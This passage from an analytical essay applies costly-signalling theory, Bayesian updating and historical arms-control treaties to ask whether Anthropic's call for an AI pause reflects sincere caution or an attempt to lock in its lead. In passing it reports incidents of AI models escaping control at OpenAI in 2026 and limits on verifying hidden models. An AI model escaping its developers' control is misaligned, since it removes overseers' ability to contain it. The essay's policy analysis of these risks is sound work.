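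Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little an observer should learn from the proposal. In an invented example, the observer starts out thinking the leader is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If 80% of sincere leaders and 60% of self-serving ones would make the proposal, the odds of sincerity become 80 to 60, a probability of 57%. If the leader then makes a concession that 50% of sincere leaders but only 5% of self-serving ones would make, the odds grow tenfold and the probability rises to 93%.

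| Belief that the leader is sincere | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% |
| After the proposal | 57% | 13% |
| If the leader then makes the concession | 93% | 60% |
| If it refuses the concession | 41% | 7% |

A refusal lowers belief in the leader's sincerity only moderately, because half of sincere leaders would refuse too. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of self-serving leaders would make the concession. If 30% would, perhaps because they would lose little by it, the trusting observer ends up 69% confident that the leader is sincere.

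Some of the quarrel over Amodei's September essay comes from what readers already thought of him. Karpf writes that nobody can read it neutrally, and that readers find support in it for whichever view they already held, whether that Amodei is the responsible AI executive or that he is a huckster.

### Concessions of the right size

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act can back up a claim that anyone could make, using education as his example. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 10, and earning it takes effort equivalent to 6 for an able student but 14 for a less able one. Only able students will earn the degree, so employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the courses were useless. If the effort were 6 for everyone, everyone would get a degree and employers would learn nothing from it. Such an act is called a costly signal, and it works because the burden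 differs between people with different qualities or motives.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a government can send such a signal. It can sink costs by paying in advance, as when it mobilizes troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually because its own public would punish it. Reiter (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who tried in the 1950s to make American promises to fight abroad believable.

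Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small sunk cost, because the company can't get the weeks back whatever China or OpenAI does. Its embedded evaluators tie its hands only loosely. They could expose a broken promise, but Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges as saying that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The law Amodei wants would make evaluators compulsory, a requirement that would be much harder to escape.

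Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states that distrust each other can use costly signals to reassure one another, if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states will. Kydd's main case is Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests for about 18 months from August 1985, but the Reagan administration treated the halt as propaganda and went on testing. The later Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe were far more convincing, since a government planning to attack the West would hardly have given up those positions.

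Kydd's condition also suggests how large a concession should be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sincere leader values a halt at 10 because it fears a disaster, and a self-serving one values it at 2 because a halt would preserve its rank. A concession has a 40% chance of bringing the follower into a halt. Otherwise, the leader loses what it gave up. The self-serving leader will then risk at most 0.4 × 2/0.6, or about 1.3, while the sincere one will risk up to 6.7. Both would make a concession below 1.3 and neither would make one above 6.7, so the follower can tell them apart only by a concession between those values. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe the signals needed as costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk.

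The useful range narrows when the self-serving leader has more to gain from a freeze. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it soon might value a frozen ranking at 8 and risk up to 5.3. The leaders with the strongest motive for lock-in are therefore the hardest to tell from sincere ones.

Even an expensive act doesn't prove that a leader's caution is sincere. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing an army costs money whether or not war comes, and also makes a government more willing to fight by raising its chance of winning. Governments sometimes bluff in Slantchev's model, but not in models where a signal has only one of these effects.

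How sure a follower needs to be that a leader's caution is sincere depends on what the follower loses by guessing wrong. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if neither rushes. With risks like these, Carlsmith argues, the race can be a "stag hunt", a game in which each side prefers to go slowly if the other does, but to rush if the other rushes.

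Adding invented values to Carlsmith's risks shows how much trust this takes. Suppose the follower values survival at 1 if it wins, 0.25 if the leader wins and 0.625 if they share power. Suppose also that each has an even chance of winning if both rush.

| Value to the follower | Leader goes slowly | Leader rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Follower goes slowly | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Follower rushes | 0.50 | 0.30 |

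The follower should go slowly only if it is at least 76% sure that the leader will too. If sincere leaders keep their word and self-serving ones cheat, the chance that the leader will go slowly equals the chance that it is sincere. The trusting observer puts that chance at 57% after the proposal, which is too low, and at 93% after the concession, which is high enough. The suspicious observer, at 60%, would still rush.

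### Seven tests

The easiest thing to observe is who stops first. A leader that stops before anyone else has agreed takes the risk that Kydd describes. But a party gives up little by stopping first if it has just finished a round of work, as the Soviet Union had when it suspended nuclear tests in 1958. A sincere leader may also refuse to go first because it fears what its rival would do. According to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Amodei would back a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China, and he warns against the United States delaying alone. Lifland would have the United States pause first, and both positions are compatible with real fear of AI.

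A sacrifice also has to leave the leader worse off than it would otherwise have been. Parrack argues that pacing may not slow the United States at all, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If so, pacing is good policy for Washington but a poor signal to Beijing, because it suits the United States anyway. Anthropic's 14-day waits also add little delay. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that AI will need six more generations of Claude models to reach the level he fears, and six such waits add up to only 12 weeks. This test is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a leader would otherwise have done. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but only the company can say how much.

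Whether the follower may catch up to the line is more revealing. If the leader considers a model at 110 safe enough to keep, it needs a reason to stop the follower at 90, and whether it has one depends on the danger. The risk that a model escapes control depends mostly on how capable and how well built it is, so a careful follower at 110 adds little to it. The risk that criminals misuse a model grows with the number of developers who might leak or sell it. Someone who mainly fears bioweapons could therefore sincerely want to keep followers below the leader's level, much as supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty feared additional nuclear states more than additional American bombs.

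People most often suspect a lock-in when the leader makes side demands that bind only the rival, and this is the main reason for suspicion in China. Such demands can still serve safety. Chip controls do so even during a halt, because a country with fewer chips would need longer to break out. A better test is whether the leader would drop the demand once the follower complied. In his second essay, Amodei still wants to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". But a leader might make such a demand in order to trade it away later, so its opening position doesn't prove that it wants a lock-in.

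The evidence that models near the line are dangerous also matters. Claims that outsiders can check are stronger evidence than warnings about models only the leader has seen, and a company's admissions about its own products are stronger than its claims about a rival's. The Hugging Face incident meets both standards because OpenAI disclosed it and METR investigated it. But a self-serving leader can also cite good evidence, and a sincere one may have to act before much evidence exists, as governments did with ozone. Followers may find their own experience most persuasive. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think China's position may well change once its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

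The rules for ending a halt show who would control it later. A leader worried about safety should want a restart once AI is safe enough, while one worried about losing its lead would want a veto over restarting. Carlsmith warns against standards as high as formal proof that AI is safe, because waiting also does harm. He puts the yearly risk of some other catastrophe destroying civilization at about 0.1%, and notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, many of whom a safe superintelligence might save. On those figures, a halt is worth continuing as long as each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A leader that insisted on near certainty and kept the veto for itself would look suspicious. But people who are sincerely afraid often can't say when development would be safe. The MIRI draft sets no end date, and few people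 suspect MIRI of protecting an AI business.

The last test is whether the proposer held the same view when its rank was different. Britain favored tariffs while catching up and free trade once it led, and China changed its mind about nuclear test bans as its own arsenal improved. A proposer is easier to believe if it wanted the rule both when it would have gained and when it would have lost. But the danger may have changed along with the rank. AI models are far more capable than they were when Anthropic was a small follower, so Amodei could honestly have changed his mind. The test also can't be applied to the many proposers that have never held a different rank, and it is harder to apply to governments because their leaders change.

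### The tests applied

The table words each test so that a yes counts toward sincerity.

| Test | Naval treaty, 1922 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | American offer on multiple warheads, 1970 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Amodei's program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the leader stop first? | No, all stop together | No, the five never stop | No, both stop together | Yes, rich countries by ten years | Anthropic slows slightly |
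| Does it give up much that it would have kept? | Perhaps | No | Some | DuPont, little | Little so far |
| May the follower catch up to the line? | Not in battleships | No | No | Partly | No |
| Do all the demands bind both sides? | Mostly | No | On paper | Mostly | No |
| Is there evidence of danger at that level? | Of ruinous cost | Yes | Yes, in theory | Partial, then strong | Some, from real incidents |
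| Can the halt end without the leader's consent? | Yes, on two years' notice | Only for a country that leaves | Never settled | Only for a country that leaves | Not settled |
| Did the proposer want it at a different rank? | No | Not the Soviet Union | Later, yes | DuPont's rank never changed | Unclear |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake because the tests overlap and several answers could be judged the opposite way. A leader that lets its follower catch up also makes a real sacrifice, so counting both would exaggerate the evidence.

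Saying "mostly" about the naval treaty is generous to the United States. The ban on new Pacific bases restricted the United States to Japan's benefit, but at the same conference the United States also got Britain to end its alliance with Japan. That left Japan more isolated, and the United States gave up nothing for it.

In 1970 the American demand for inspectors at missile sites applied equally to both countries, but American officials knew that only the Soviets would find it intolerable. An AI treaty can also have equal terms but unequal effects. A worldwide ban on distillation would apply to American and Chinese companies alike, but it would restrict the company with the best model less, because that company has no better model to distill from.

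American negotiators pressed for limits on multiple warheads after losing their lead, as the last cell for the 1970 talks shows, but this may not have been sincere caution. By then the largest Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than American ones, so limits again suited the United States. A party can hold the same view whether it is ahead or behind and serve its own interests both times.

Whether the ozone treaty looks like a lock-in or sincere caution depends on who counts as the leader. Rich countries cut ozone-depleting chemicals first and paid poorer ones to follow, while DuPont gave up a cheap product for one it expected to be more profitable. A delegate from India and a small chemical producer could therefore have applied the same tests to the treaty and reached different conclusions.

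Amodei's record on pauses is the hardest case to judge. In 2023, when OpenAI led and Anthropic followed, he didn't support a pause. Now that Anthropic leads, he wants the field to slow down, which looks like the pattern that List saw in British trade policy. But the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have held back OpenAI without affecting Anthropic, so a purely self-serving follower should have welcomed it. Amodei's explanation, that the models were still too weak for a pause to be useful, fits his behavior better than self-interest does. It would be stronger evidence if he had given it in detail in 2023 rather than in his September essay three years later. His interest in AI's dangers, at least, predates Anthropic, as he was publishing research on them in 2016.

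The answers for 2026 also differ between companies and countries. Anthropic's waits and evaluators are modest but real steps that its American competitors haven't all matched. Toward China, the program offers almost nothing that passes a test, apart from the evidence of danger, so a reasonable observer in Beijing would learn little from it. Amodei could still be sincere, since a sincere person who distrusted the Chinese government might propose exactly this.

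### Motives are usually mixed

It may be naive to sort leaders into sincere and self-serving. The Baruch Plan had idealists among its drafters and a negotiator who was content to see it fail. Karpf attributes both real concern and commercial ambition to Amodei. Leicht and Singer say the leading companies see slowing down as "enlightened self-interest" because they would like to understand the technology better before going further. On that account, sincere caution and self-interest both favor slowing down, at least for now.

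The important question is which motive Anthropic acts on when caution and commercial interest conflict. Karpf predicts that Anthropic will revise its proposals if they get in its way, and events could test this. Keeping its 14-day wait might mean falling behind a competitor that has none, or an evaluator might write a damaging report just before a major release. If Anthropic kept its commitments in such cases, outsiders would learn more about its motives than they could from another essay.

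Amodei argues that leading helps safety because a company with responsible practices can more easily get others to adopt them from first place, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. He may be right, but the argument makes his position hard to test, because almost any step that protects Anthropic's lead can count as caution. An outsider can still ask how much of that lead Anthropic would give up for a given reduction in risk. As far as outsiders can see, the amount so far is a few weeks.

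Motives are even more mixed in governments than in companies, because the people who propose a policy often aren't the ones who carry it out. *Getting Your Message Across*, which examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, argues that officials believe foreign reassurances when the leaders offering them have made themselves politically vulnerable at home. By that standard, an American president who signed a law slowing American companies, and risked blame for any Chinese gains, would give Beijing stronger evidence of sincerity than an executive could. President Trump has so far opposed slowing American companies.

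### A selfish warning can still be true

As with Yandle's bootleggers, showing that a leader is entirely self-serving wouldn't show that the danger is unreal. Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. Take an observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that models at 120 are dangerous. Suppose a sincere leader would issue a warning 80% of the time if they were and 20% of the time if they weren't, while a self-serving leader would issue one 60% of the time either way. (These numbers are invented too.)

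| What the observer thinks of the leader | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| Certainly sincere | 63% |
| Equally likely to be either | 43% |
| Certainly self-serving | 30% |

Learning that the leader is self-serving takes the observer back to 30% but no lower, because a warning the leader would have given anyway isn't evidence in either direction. Critics are therefore wrong to conclude that a warning is false because the leader would have given it anyway. Supporters also make a mistake when they treat a company's warning as strong evidence even though the company profits from it.

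An observer can also look for evidence about the danger that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, such as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of Chinese scientists like Andrew Yao. The more of this evidence there is, the less a leader's sincerity matters in judging the danger.

A follower can therefore judge whether a halt is worth joining without settling why the leader wants it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does badly in the table, yet most of its members were probably safer with it than without it. A follower deciding whether to sign should compare the halt with what would happen otherwise, including the chance of disaster.

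A leader's motive matters where the follower must rely on its word. Only the leader knows what its unreleased models can do, and its promise to lift chip controls later is only as reliable as its intention to keep it. A follower could sensibly accept a capability trigger proposed by a self-serving leader while refusing to rely on the leader's claims about those models or its promise to lift the controls.

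### Concessions that help a careless rival

The most serious objection to these tests is that passing them might make the world more dangerous. A careful leader that proved its sincerity by stopping could let a less careful rival take the lead.

Carlsmith distinguishes between burning a lead, which means slowing down while still ahead, and dropping out of the race. In the index example, the leader has four months to burn. Stopping for two of them would give up a real part of its lead but still leave it 10 points ahead. Under Lifland's proposal, if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means. A temporary pause like this risks a known amount, which is roughly what Kydd's condition requires. If Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage in computing power is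 correct, that advantage would also let the United States regain speed after a failed offer.

The objection assumes that the rival is less careful, and that needs its own evidence. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". Yet the best-known escapes of 2026 happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic has reported milder incidents. This may only mean that American models are more capable or that American companies disclose more, but it still makes the contrast in care less obvious than Amodei suggests.

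Some concessions hurt the leader without helping the rival build anything. A company could give up profits from an exempted model, accept liability for harm, or let evaluators publish reports that it can't edit. These are good evidence that the company isn't after money, but weak evidence that its country isn't trying to stay ahead, because a government that cared only about its lead would willingly let its companies earn less. To convince its critics, the leader has to give up some of what they suspect it of wanting. For the United States and China that is relative power, so a convincing concession has to carry some risk.

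### Terms that need less trust

Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions* that institutions can influence governments by creating commitments or serving as costly signals. A follower that can't tell from the leader's signals whether it is sincere can still look for commitments that bind the leader whatever its motives.

Inspection helps tell a lock-in from sincere caution. Leicht and Singer argue that where trust is scarce, companies need verification tools to show that they have kept their promises. But the choice of inspector matters. Karpf asks who would pay Anthropic's embedded evaluators. If the company paid them, they would depend on it, and if they earned a fifth as much as the staff beside them, they would end up applying for jobs there. The follower could avoid this problem by appointing some of the inspectors at the leader's sites, as the MIRI draft would allow.

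Countries can also rely on physical arrangements instead of trust. Carlsmith mentions that they might agree to build data centers in ways that leave the centers vulnerable to attack if cooperation breaks down. Cheating would then be riskier for the leader, because its rival could respond by attacking the data centers. But the rival could also attack them in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

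Automatic terms leave less room for bad faith. A treaty could say that chip controls lapse once inspectors certify that China has kept to the limit for six months, without a further decision in Washington. It could also let the follower advance to the leader's level before the limit rises, or require both sides to vote to renew the halt. A leader interested in safety would give up much less under each of these terms than one interested in rank, so accepting them would be some evidence that a leader cares about safety. Even a selfish leader might accept some of them, since in Gan's model an agreement with more equal shares lasts longer.

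Timing can also help tell a lock-in from sincere caution. A line set far beyond current models' capabilities favors no developer in particular. The red line on self-improvement that scientists drew in 2024 was an example, but the chance to agree on such a distant line is shrinking as models improve.

None of these terms would work without reliable inspection, and Leicht and Singer call the science of verification "nascent". Inspectors can count chips in a declared building fairly well, but they can't reliably confirm that a company isn't keeping a stronger model to itself or that its researchers have stopped looking for better training methods. A follower would still have to decide whether to believe the leader on those points.
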